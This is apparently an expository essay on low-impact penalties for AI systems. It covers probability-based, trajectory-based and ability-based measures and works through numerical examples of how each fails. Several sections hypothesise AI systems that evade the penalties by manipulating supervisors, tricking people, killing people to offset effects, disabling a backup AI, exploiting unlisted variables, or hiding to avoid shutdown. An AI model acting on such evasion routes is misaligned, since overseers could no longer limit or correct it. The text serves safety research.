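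An agent that changes the 31st digit moves x by 2⁻³¹, which is less than half a billionth. The gap doubles at every step. After 30 steps it is one half, and the altered digit, now in the leading position, alone decides whether the storm hits. In this example, the altered digit drops off one step later and the two worlds become identical again. A real disturbance would also alter the later digits, so the worlds would stay different.

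If each digit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the map is mixing. Someone who knows only the first 30 digits can predict the leading digit for the next 29 steps, but at step 30 the chance of a 1 is exactly one half. The table compares four things an agent could do to the 31st digit, as they look to someone who doesn't know its default value.

| What the agent does to the 31st digit | Average change in x after 30 steps | Chance that the storm hits | KL divergence from the default |
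|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Flips it, whatever it is | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Replaces it with a coin toss | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sets it to 1 | 1/4 | 1 | ln 2, or 0.69 nats |

The agent that always flips the digit produces the largest trajectory difference, although it has no effect on the odds. The coin toss and the deliberate choice each change the digit half the time, so they have the same average trajectory difference, even though only the deliberate choice steers the outcome. The KL divergence distinguishes them correctly, and it doesn't depend on how small the push was. Moving x by less than half a billionth gives a divergence of 0.69 nats if it determines a digit that was uncertain, and determining ten such digits gives 6.9 nats.

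### Comparing probabilities instead of worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein turned to probabilities for the same reason. The fundamental challenge for low impact, they write, is that any action or inaction changes the arrangement of particles, and the change grows with time. They asked what changes one could predict from knowing that the AI was on. X is the event that the start signal switches the AI on, and ¬X is the event that something blocks the signal. An AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

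One of their proposals is coarse-graining, which treats worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen set of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. They expect to need millions or billions of such variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. A variable that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption, has to stay off the list. The whole country's consumption can go on it if the AI's share would disappear in the noise. If V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w, the impact is

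R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The AI estimates these probabilities itself, and the authors count its ignorance as an advantage. If it can't predict a chaotic variable, its two estimates will be nearly equal, so an accidental effect on that variable adds little to the penalty. A deliberate effect would still make the estimates differ.

This formula has a flaw that gets worse as the list grows. With 30 variables that each take one of two values at random, there are about a billion possible lists, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI fixes one variable, half of the lists become twice as likely and the other half become impossible, but no list's probability changes by more than one in a billion, so R is almost zero. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, avoids this because an event can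 combine many lists. The probability that the fixed variable has its chosen value rises from one half to 1, so the total variation is one half. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum as one possibility and said that softer versions might work, so this flaw is a reason to replace the formula rather than to abandon coarse-graining.

Naiff and Goel's version of the idea takes the expected value of the largest gap between the variables in the actual world and in the baseline, so it again compares particular worlds. If one of the variables is the air pressure in Dhaka on some day next year, its values in the two worlds will usually differ whatever the AI does.

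Armstrong and Levinstein also consider how important it is to know that someone switched the AI on. Take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, including as far as possible everything that humans might care about, and a large set ℱ of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. Then

R = max |E(u′ | S ∪ X) − E(u′ | S ∪ ¬X)|,

where the maximum is over every u′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from ℱ. If the AI has low impact, learning that it was on should not much change how well anyone expects things to go, whatever else they know. In a chaotic world, this requirement can be too strict. Suppose that ℱ includes facts detailed enough to fix next month's weather both for the case where the signal gets through and for the case where it doesn't. Someone who knew those facts could work out that the signal decides whether a hurricane strikes, and R would be large even for an AI that sat idle. The designers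 would therefore have to limit ℱ to things that somebody could realistically find out.

Another of their measures is undetectability. If someone lived in London in the nineteenth century and left no record of any kind, that person probably had little impact. Let b be the background information from before the AI started, and let g be the state of the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. The authors would like

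R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

to be zero. P stands for the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would assign, and E′ for the AI's own expectation, since the AI can only estimate what such a reasoner would conclude. But an ideal reasoner who could examine the whole world might always be able to tell that the AI had been on. The authors therefore ask how much evidence the reasoner would need. If g^ρ is a random sample containing a proportion ρ of all the data in g, then R is the smallest ρ for which

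E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10,

or for which the expected inverse ratio is above 10. An AI that remakes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to expose it. This means that R is small for a conspicuous AI and large for a discreet one. Subtracting μR from the task score, as in their general formula, would punish the discreet one, so the penalty needs the opposite sign.

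The threshold of 10, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary, also lets an AI steer some outcomes. If an AI settles one fifty-fifty question and leaves no other trace, the result is twice as likely with the AI as without it. Settling three such questions makes this ratio 8, which stays below the threshold however much evidence the reasoner examines. A fourth raises it to 16, above the threshold.

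Finally, Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing the two distributions abstractly, without choosing variables or facts. They expect a powerful AI to concentrate the future on a few outcomes, which should affect the shape of the distribution, such as its peaks and variance. They admit that an AI might produce a distribution that formally resembles the default one but is still highly optimized for the AI's goal.

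KL divergence looks like the obvious choice for this comparison, but it fails in their setting because every full description of a world includes whether the signal got through. Worlds where something blocked it have probability zero given X, so

KL(P(·|¬X) ‖ P(·|X)) = ∞,

and it remains infinite however little the AI does. The authors suggest trying divergences that have an upper limit, though a limit doesn't solve the problem by itself. Total variation never exceeds 1, but here it always equals 1, because the event that the signal got through has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other. The penalty would be finite and would still be the same for every action.

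Squared distance is also a bounded divergence, but it still varies when two distributions have no worlds in common. It then equals the sum of the squares of all their probabilities, which is large only if one of them concentrates on very few worlds. It would therefore be large if an AI narrowed the future to a handful of exact states, but close to zero if the AI killed everyone and left the atoms to scatter at random. Coarse-graining is the better solution. Once the description leaves out the wire and everything else that directly reveals the AI, the KL divergence is finite, provided that every remaining list of values is possible both with and without the AI.

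### Foreseeable to whom

A distribution difference depends on whose probabilities it uses. The online discussion *Does butterfly affect?* began with the claim that a wing flap doesn't cause a hurricane in any reasonable sense, because its effect doesn't rise above the constant background noise. One commenter replied that this noise is only the forecaster's ignorance. Adding a wing flap makes no meaningful difference to today's forecasts, but a sufficiently advanced forecaster who tracked all the other wing flaps might see it change the chance of a tornado.

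The doubling map shows how this affects an impact penalty. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent sure that the 31st digit is 0 by default. If the agent replaces the digit with a coin toss, the chance of a 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the KL divergence is 1.61 nats. This is more than twice the divergence from deliberately choosing the digit when the predictor knows nothing about it. If the predictor is certain of the default, the coin toss has an infinite divergence. For a perfect predictor, each distribution shrinks to a single trajectory, so comparing distributions is the same as comparing trajectories, and the penalty for ordinary actions reaches its maximum again.

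Using a less capable predictor doesn't solve this. If the penalty relies on a model that only tracks the first 20 digits, the model assigns the storm a probability of one half whatever the agent does to the 31st. An agent that can read and set that digit will control every storm without penalty. To distinguish random effects from deliberate ones, the predictor must include how the agent decides but not what the digit would have been. In practice, this requires knowing a capable system's goals and how well it can predict the results of its actions. An impact penalty was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

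In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI uses its own predictions, so the penalty covers the effects it foresees. This should penalize deliberate steering, since an agent that aims at an outcome expects to make it more likely. But a system can also lower its penalty by not looking into the consequences of a plan. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent has an incentive to change its own world model so that it "believes" its impact is low. They consider this problem as important as choosing the baseline or the measure, and they found little work on it in low-impact research.

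A related worry on Arbital is that counting only foreseeable effects might let an AI release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. But an AI can foresee deaths without knowing who will die. If a poison gives each of a million people a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the AI can predict about a thousand deaths, and a measure that includes the number of deaths will register a very large change. The objection does hold for an AI that doesn't know whether the substance is poisonous, especially if it has avoided finding out.

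Some effects that people don't care about are also foreseeable. Naiff and Goel retell a problem of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. The AI can predict the shift, so the measure can't exclude it as chaotic or unknown. Someone has to decide that planetary orbits a billion years from now matter less than people, which brings human values back into the measure.

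Arbital also warns that a penalty may work until the agent's model improves. During training, an AI might model the world simply, with each action affecting only a few things. The penalty then favors plans with few side effects, and the designers see the behavior they hoped for. Later the AI learns that every action influences everything in its future, or that a system it had treated as stable is chaotic. The penalty then reaches its maximum for every plan, so it no longer affects which one the AI chooses. By that time the AI may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

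How suddenly this happens depends on the measure. If it uses probabilities, each improvement in prediction adds a little to the impact of ordinary actions. In the doubling map, predicting one step further requires twice the precision, so going from 30 steps to 60 requires about a billion times as much. A penalty of this kind would become stricter gradually as the AI's forecasts improved. If doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI would tend toward inaction, which its designers would at least notice. The failure in Arbital's example is abrupt because the measure counts the things an action affects, and that count can jump from a few to everything when the AI adopts a new theory of the world.

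### Breakfast on election day

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which a small action has an important result. On the day of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor effects could have swung an election that close.

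In Filan's version, the voter, Charlie, reacts predictably. Without the AI, he would eat apricots and vote for Alice. If the AI makes biscuits, which he prefers, he will vote for Bob. As Filan reads Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning, the AI should make the biscuits. Filan is not so sure, because an agent allowed to decide many close calls can put a great deal of selection pressure on important features of the world. Impact penalties typically make the AI serve apricots, since Charlie would have eaten them without it.

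Filan also describes a variation that Armstrong suggested. The AI can make either a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast", which is better than any other breakfast and can be made only by this AI. Charlie will vote for Norman if he gets the normal breakfast and for Meg if he gets the mega-breakfast. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make the normal breakfast, and he takes this as some reason to favor apricots in the original case.

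The two positions are compatible because the two voters differ. Nobody can predict how the capricious voter will react, so his breakfast leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as the butterfly does. Charlie's AI knows what each breakfast will do, but its effect on elections still depends on how it chooses. A cook who always makes what the voter likes best will tip some close elections toward each party, and across many elections neither side gains. If the cook instead picks each breakfast for its effect on the vote, the same side will win every time. Settling one evenly balanced election adds 0.69 nats to the second cook's measured impact, which a penalty light enough to allow any useful work may well permit. Twenty such elections add 13.9 nats, about the same as making a one-in-a-million event certain.

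## Steering that an impact measure does not register

An impact measure registers some impact from a cook who chooses every breakfast to favor one political party, because his choices shift the election odds. It can register none from other agents who shift the odds much further, even when it compares probabilities and covers the right variables. The simplest example involves two such agents.

### Two agents that back each other up

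Two AIs could share a task and normally divide the work, with each doing all of it if the other did nothing. Each AI calculates that the task would get done without it, so it rates its own impact as close to zero. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem.

Suppose the task succeeds with probability 0.99 if one or both AIs are running, and with probability 0.001 if neither is. Taking away the first AI leaves the success rate at 0.99, so its minimum impact is 0 nats. The same is true of the second. Taking away both gives

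0.99 ln(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.999) ≈ 6.78 nats.

The pair has made a one-in-a-thousand event almost certain, and neither AI is penalized for it. A different deviation measure wouldn't help, because the world with one AI missing is nearly identical to the actual world. The stepwise baseline also fails, because the other AI is ready to take over at every step. An agent that pushes toward an already likely target also has little measured impact, but that target would have been likely without any agent.

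The second AI need not exist yet. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one where the start signal fails, and they remark in a footnote that people would then probably try again to switch the AI on. If a later attempt works 95 percent of the time, the task has a 0.94 chance of success even when the first signal fails, and the AI's minimum impact drops from 6.78 nats to 0.033. Any company that had paid for a system and found it idle would restart or replace it, so this is probably the normal case. Armstrong and Levinstein thought existing techniques could make an AI disregard later attempts, but they did not work out the details.

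An agent that handles several tasks could also build its own backup. In Arbital's version, it does so during the first task, which adds nothing to its impact because the two agents together do what the first would have done alone. By the second task, each agent has the other as a backup. The designers could make the agent count the backup's effect on later penalties, but an agent that minimizes impact across tasks also has a reason to control the weather in advance, or to persuade its programmers to assign easier tasks.

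Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to whether the other exists and to what it produces. They cite a method that *Utility vs Probability* explains. When an AI compares two actions, its expected gain from choosing one over the other is

P(on) × (gain if on) + P(off) × (gain if off),

where "on" means that the other AI is running. Doubling the first gain affects the AI's choice exactly as doubling the odds of "on" would. Multiplying it by zero makes the AI choose as though the other were certainly off, even though it still believes, correctly, that the other is on. Each AI then compares a success rate of 0.99 with one of 0.001, and each registers the full 6.78 nats.

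This is simple only if neither AI can affect whether the other runs. Suppose the penalty's weight is 0.05. An AI that finishes the task alone scores 0.99 − 0.05 × 6.78, or about 0.65, while every world where the other AI runs now scores zero, so the first AI would gain by disabling the second. To prevent this, the designers can add a constant to the score in those worlds, here 0.65, so that the AI expects the same score either way. The right constant depends on the AI's probability estimates, so nobody can set it from outside. The right constant can also change. An AI may be indifferent between heads and tails until someone it dislikes bets on heads, so it needs a separate constant for every event that could happen before the coin lands. The calculation gets harder with several agents. A reader of Armstrong's *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents* objected that it requires counterfactuals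 about how another agent reasons, and could not see how a system would handle them.

Indifference also fails in the opposite case, where the task needs both AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in an example where an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a large impact. So one AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate, and each has a low-impact goal that counts only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice does, so she can give the correct x-coordinate without incurring an impact penalty. Bob can give the correct y-coordinate for the same reason, and the laser hits the asteroid.

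The table gives the minimum impact of each AI in nats, with the same success rates as before.

| Task | Each AI, with the other running | Each AI, as if the other were off | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either AI can finish it alone | 0 | 6.78 | 6.78 |
| It needs both AIs | 6.78 | 0 | 6.78 |

Armstrong and Levinstein want the result in the lower row because their example is two AIs deflecting an asteroid. Two AIs that each contributed half of a disaster would also each register zero. Designers could calculate both columns and use the larger number, but this fails with three AIs when any two of them can finish the task. If the other two are on, removing one AI doesn't change the outcome because the remaining two still succeed. If the other two are treated as off, removing it doesn't change the outcome either, because one AI can't finish the task alone. Each AI therefore registers zero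 in both columns, while the three together register 6.78.

Turner suspected that a better method would resemble the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. It assigns each AI 3.39 nats in both rows of the table, and 2.26 nats in the three-agent case. Computing it requires a complete list of the agents and a separate comparison world for every possible subset of them, which is more than a billion worlds for 30 agents. Dividing the impact among agents also weakens the penalty. If a hundred interchangeable AIs did the job, each would be penalized for only 0.07 nats while getting full credit for the task. Designers would have to penalize each one for the whole impact.

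The laser scheme also works only if Alice and Bob can't observe each other. If they are robots that can see each other, each has to act as though the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behavior to become undefined. Alice could instead write a program, based on her concept of low impact, that keeps running in a world where Bob is on. But her concept could be "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on", which has no impact in the only worlds she counts, those where Bob is off. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to tell such artificial concepts from natural ones. *High impact from low impact, continued* says the scheme has a critical flaw and suggests that a robot would probably be safe if its program didn't refer, even implicitly, to the other AI or its features. Checking a capable system's program for implicit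 references could be as hard as checking it for safety.

### Undoing the consequences

An AI that acts alone can lower its measured impact by canceling the effects of its own success. In the cancer example, an AI whose cure saves 10 million people a year could kill 10 million others, and the measured change in deaths would be zero. Once the AI in Filan's version of the pink-car example has painted the car, the owner will notice and say so online, which will change many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The AI can avoid this by tricking the owner into not noticing. In Arbital's most extreme example, an AI whose task makes hostile AI less likely sets up random generators of hostile AI to compensate.

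The starting-state baseline and the baseline of inaction from the start both reward these tricks. The inaction baseline performs worst when the task is to prevent a catastrophe. If an AI deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, the comparison world has no people in it, so everything people do from then on counts as a deviation.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset and is still common. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it partly because the agent then receives no penalty for standing still.

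Filan describes a case, suggested by Adam Gleave, in which an impact measure penalizes an AI for preventing harm. The AI is building a nuclear power plant that can already run and soon will, but the safety features are unfinished, so the plant will release radiation if the AI stops now. The stepwise baseline therefore treats the release as the default outcome. The AI is penalized for the release when it builds the reactor, and again for preventing the release when it adds the safety features. An AI penalized only for making things worse, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, could add them without penalty, but then the measure has to include a judgment about which changes are bad.

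Part of the problem is the inaction rollout, which assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without allowing for the landing, and would rather simulate what the agent actually plans to do next. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest having the agent choose a whole sequence of actions and compare it with doing nothing for the same period. The agent can then open a door, go out and close it again without being penalized for the draft. But within that period it can also cancel effects that people wanted, and the penalty does not cover anything that happens afterward. Naiff and Goel think that short-term offsetting is tolerable and long-term offsetting much less so, because by then other people have made plans that depend on the change.

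Krakovna's group proposed keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that undoing the task loses the reward. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage, that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

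 Rewarding the AI for every cured patient doesn't stop it from killing other people to keep the number of deaths level.

Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph and forbidding the agent to interfere with whatever follows from the goal. The agent could close the door behind it, because the open door was only a means, but it could not hide the pink car. This works if the task has a definite goal state and someone has the graph. But the spread of self-replicating pink paint also follows from the car being pink, so the agent would have no reason to stop it. Arbital considers separating such effects by how typical they are, since most ways of painting a car lead its owner to notice, while very few lead to replicating machines. That rule gives the wrong answer for shutting down a nuclear plant, where people would want the AI to err on the side of preventing a radiation leak, even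 if a typical shutdown released some radiation.

A distribution difference handles offsetting better than any of these repairs. Suppose that by default there is a 0.01 chance that someone cures cancer, and that deaths fall in 99.9 percent of the worlds where this happens. If the AI makes the cure certain and lets deaths fall, the outcome has a default probability of 0.00999, and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. If it makes the cure certain and holds deaths level, the default probability is 0.00001 and the divergence is 11.5 nats. Killing people to hold deaths level therefore adds 6.9 nats, because a cure without fewer deaths is very unlikely by default. The measure has to score the cure and the death rate jointly. If it scored them separately and added the results, holding deaths level would again incur the smaller penalty.

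Armstrong and Levinstein use the same idea when they condition on success. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and people announce a year later that the advice was good. The penalty compares worlds with the AI and this announcement to worlds with the announcement but no AI, where a random message happened to be lucky. It therefore doesn't penalize getting rich or the ordinary consequences of getting rich. They want the lucky outcome to be reasonably likely without the AI. In one version, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, so the chance of that outcome without the AI is one in a thousand.

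That condition excludes the hardest tasks, such as making Yudkowsky's identical strawberries. If such strawberries appeared in a world without this AI, some other very capable system would most likely have made them, and it might have changed a great deal else. An AI that matched that world could change just as much.

### Holding the world on its baseline

An AI can also lower a trajectory difference by controlling everything that would otherwise drift. Arbital gives the example of an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. In another of its examples, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. If a measure's minimum is badly placed, freezing all matter might produce the lowest score.

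An invented example shows why the penalty encourages this. Suppose any ordinary plan has an impact of 1,000 because its effects on the weather grow. A second plan does the same task, then steers the weather, the markets and the people back to where they would have been, for an impact of 1. Both succeed with probability 0.99. At a weight of 0.0005, the ordinary plan scores 0.49 and the controlling plan 0.9895. At a weight of 0.001, the ordinary plan scores −0.01, so an AI limited to ordinary plans would stay idle, while an AI capable of the controlling plan would still score 0.989. The controlling plan's advantage is 999 times the weight, so designers who raised the weight in response to alarming behavior would make control more attractive.

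Here only a very strong optimizer can bring the measured impact close to zero, which is the reverse of the hope that strong steering would show up as large impact. In the doubling map, suppose a disturbance has replaced the next 30 binary digits of the state with random ones. To keep the state on its default path for 30 steps, the agent has to restore all 30 digits, which would happen by chance about once in a billion times. By Yudkowsky's measure, the agent needs 30 bits of optimization to restore a single number for 30 steps.

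The starting-state baseline has a cruder version of the same fault. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of work at DeepMind and by Turner's group, reports that two of the main measures made an agent interfere with the sushi under this baseline. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, did not. It avoided the interference only because the agent could never return, so the penalty was always at its maximum and was the same for every move, whatever its effects.

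A penalty with no upper limit gives an AI another reason for excessive control. If the AI sees a one-in-a-billion chance of an event with an impact of a trillion, that event adds 1,000 to its expected impact, as much as the whole ordinary plan above. The AI would then put its effort into making an unlikely event even less likely. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that would have had this effect because it was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. It concludes that a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks.

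The stepwise baseline removes most of the incentive for stasis, because changes that have already happened become part of the comparison world. Comparing probabilities also removes it, because an AI that lets the weather drift and one that restores it to its default path both leave the odds unchanged, so neither is penalized. A distribution difference therefore gives an AI no reason to seize control of the weather, but it would not register the control of an AI that had seized it for some other reason.

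### Getting people to do it

People react to what an AI does, and an impact measure has to attribute those reactions to someone. In Filan's supervisor case, an AI receives one task a day. One evening it predicts that the next day's task will probably be drastic, such as causing an ice age. It can wait, or it can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Whether manipulation is wrong depends partly on whom the designers trust. If a company sells the AI to thousands of strangers, the designers may prefer that it deflect drastic requests. If the operator represents an agreement among everyone affected, the AI clearly shouldn't deflect them.

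Filan first wrote that every published method, in its default form, would fail this test by manipulating the supervisor. A commenter asked whether the stepwise baseline would pass. Filan initially said no, because an idle AI would ignore the drastic request, so carrying it out would count as a large impact. He then withdrew this answer, because stepwise methods often compare acting now and then staying idle with staying idle throughout. The AI does nothing tomorrow in either case, so neither includes an ice age, and manipulating the supervisor tonight doesn't lower tonight's penalty.

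Filan's correction holds for an AI that considers one evening at a time, but an AI that adds up its scores over several days can still gain from manipulation. Suppose each completed task scores 1, minus a penalty of 5 for causing an ice age or 0.01 for setting the table. Tomorrow the AI would refuse a request for an ice age and score 0, but would accept a request to set the table and score 0.99. If it expects the ice age request, it gains by manipulating tonight to get the other one, as long as the penalty for doing so is below 0.99. Without any impact penalty, both tasks would score 1 and the AI would have no reason to interfere. Filan lists the possible remedies: limit how well the AI can predict future tasks, limit its ability to manipulate, or design it to accept direction for its own sake. The first two make the AI less useful, and the third is a separate safety problem that impact measures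 were not meant to solve.

In the coerced-impact case, an AI can best achieve its goal with tiny robots that consume the world, but a tasty sandwich would serve almost as well. It can make the sandwich, release the robots, or say something that leads people to build and release them. If the measure exempts whatever people do, the third option incurs no penalty. Under every published method that Filan knew of, the AI would make the sandwich, because these methods do not exempt people's reactions.

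Turner argued that the two cases are linked. If an AI is penalized for everything that would not have happened without it, the penalty includes what people decide to do in response, so the AI has a reason to stop them from deciding. Turner calls such an agent clingy. The alternative is to recompute the comparison after each of the AI's actions, with people free to respond to what it has done so far. If the AI moves a vase and someone then chooses to smash it, the smashing is attributed to that person. This removes the clinginess, but the AI can now threaten or persuade people into doing its work. Turner's version also assumes that the AI can identify every relevant agent and predict them all perfectly.

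One commenter replied that depriving people of their choices is a very large effect, so an AI penalized for people's reactions might avoid influencing them. Turner did not see how to count "stopping people from having effects" without creating a strong incentive to offset. The commenter thought the real choice was between baselines. Measuring against inaction from the start penalizes manipulation but encourages offsetting, while the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but leaves room for manipulation. I have found no published measure that avoids both problems.

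A test that could tell a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons would settle the matter, provided it didn't require first deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. Turner became more pessimistic about finding such a test. Naiff and Goel add that an agent can get around penalties on its own abilities by persuading a human instead of building a helper agent. A measure based on the state of the world doesn't have that gap, since it counts the broken vase whoever broke it, but this puts it on the clingy side of Turner's trade-off.

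### What the list leaves out

All of these cases exploit the comparison world, but an AI can instead work through variables that the measure doesn't include. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to close this gap by listing billions of variables. They picture the variables as the walls of a box in a very high-dimensional space, with the world without the AI inside. The AI has to satisfy every constraint at once, so each new variable should make it harder to find a harmful plan that fits. The variables don't need careful definitions. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange can be defined as whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even though the wire would carry noise in a world with no exchange.

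The argument is strong if the variables fail independently. If each has a 1 percent chance of catching a given harmful plan, 1,000 variables miss it about 4 times in 100,000, and a million practically never do. But people choose the variables, or design the procedure that chooses them, so the variables miss some of the same plans. Suppose that one harmful plan in a trillion goes undetected by every variable that anyone would think to list. Adding more variables of the same kind doesn't reduce that fraction. Designers who test a million plans will almost certainly not find such a plan, but an AI that searches a trillion has a 63 percent chance of finding one, and an AI that searches ten trillion is nearly certain to.

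The search also tends to favor plans that exploit gaps in the measure. Arbital points out that if the best plan has a high impact, the best plan after adding a penalty may be a similar one whose impact the measure happens not to count. The more an accurate measure would restrict the AI, the more the AI gains from a gap in an inaccurate one. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the AI may think of a loophole that people cannot, and hope that more analysis will make this less likely.

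Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show that an AI needs little cleverness to cause effects an impact measure does not register. The AI is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions have equal output, but one releases ten tonnes of harmless oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. The AI chooses the poison at any penalty weight low enough for it to run the plant at all. The measure includes mass but not toxicity, so the penalty gives the AI its only reason to prefer the worse reaction.

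Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled the general problem in 2020. In their model, as the philosophy paper *Against proxy* describes it, the state of the world is a list of features, and an AI maximizes a proxy because nobody can write down the true utility. *Against proxy* agrees that relying on a proxy can eventually turn out badly, but argues that other conditions describe the failure better. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell judge the outcome against what would happen with no optimization. Work on side effects uses a similar baseline, but to measure how much has changed rather than how well things have gone. An impact penalty is therefore a proxy too, and an AI can score well on it while things go badly.

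In another footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein give their list of variables a more limited purpose, which is to detect an AI while it is still gathering power and cannot yet hide the signs. An extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set every variable to whatever value it liked, including the value it would have had by default. For early detection, a few variables about who controls money, computers and weapons are more useful than a billion about air pressure and planetary rotation, because an AI would have to disturb those few early.

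## Penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve

An AI that has quietly gained control of most of the world's computers may have changed very little else so far. Air pressure, share prices and death rates are where they would have been anyway, so an impact measure that compares states of the world would be close to zero. But the AI could now achieve far more than before, so Krakovna's group and Turner's group built impact measures that compare abilities instead of states.

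Acquiring money, computers or time changes an agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal, so the penalty should apply at that point, before the agent has used them for anything. Ordinary damage changes abilities too. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out that spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. They think of design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch the agent pursue it, and correct the reward when something goes wrong. Correction only helps if the agent can still achieve what the corrected reward specifies, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue goals it hasn't been given yet.

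Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested penalizing an agent's empowerment, which measures how much its actions can influence future states. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too heavily on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing only reductions in empowerment, but an agent could destroy the sushi on a conveyor belt and avoid the penalty by putting a vase in its place, because the option it gained would offset the one it lost. Turner's and Krakovna's groups therefore track many abilities separately.

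### The two formulas

Relative reachability starts from how quickly an agent could get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ].

N is the number of steps the agent needs, the maximum is over everything the agent could do, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The measure then compares the current state, c, with the baseline state, b:

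d = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0).

The sum runs over all n possible states s. Taking the maximum with zero limits the sum to states that have become harder to reach.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand in for goals they might later want the agent to pursue. The quantity Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

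Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses. Because the units of a reward function are arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability if it does nothing, Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its task and λ is the penalty's weight.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door, with a vase in its way and an electric cart beside it. One auxiliary goal is to put the vase on a table, and the other is to get to a charger. Each goal is worth 1 if the robot has already achieved it, and that value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step still needed. If the robot waits, the vase goal is two steps away and the charger four, so they are worth 0.81 and 0.66. If it walks straight ahead, it breaks the vase but gets within three steps of the charger. If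 it walks around the vase, the vase goal is three steps away and the charger still four. If it takes the cart, its speed doubles, so the vase goal is one step away and the charger two.

| Action | Vase on table | Robot at charger | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
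| Walk around the vase | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Take the cart | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.17 |

For relative reachability, the example treats the two goals as the only states. Breaking the vase loses 0.81 on one of them, and the gain on the charger doesn't count, so the average over the two is 0.41. Attainable utility counts both the loss of 0.81 and the gain of 0.07, which add up to 0.88. Dividing by the scale of 1.47 gives 0.60.

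Suppose the task is worth 1 if the robot walks through the vase or takes the cart, and 0.95 if it walks around the vase, which takes longer. With a weight of 0.67 on the attainable utility penalty, walking through the vase scores 0.60, taking the cart 0.89 and walking around 0.91, so the robot walks around. With a weight of 1 on the relative reachability penalty, the cart has the highest score, 1, so the robot takes it. The robot avoids breaking the vase in both cases, but only relative reachability lets it become more powerful without a penalty.

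### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses, although penalizing a robot for taking a cart looks like a nuisance. They include gains because of the case in which people are about to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it is switched off and can't achieve anything. If it hides in the factory instead, its abilities are higher than in that baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not restrain it. Nobody could then correct it.

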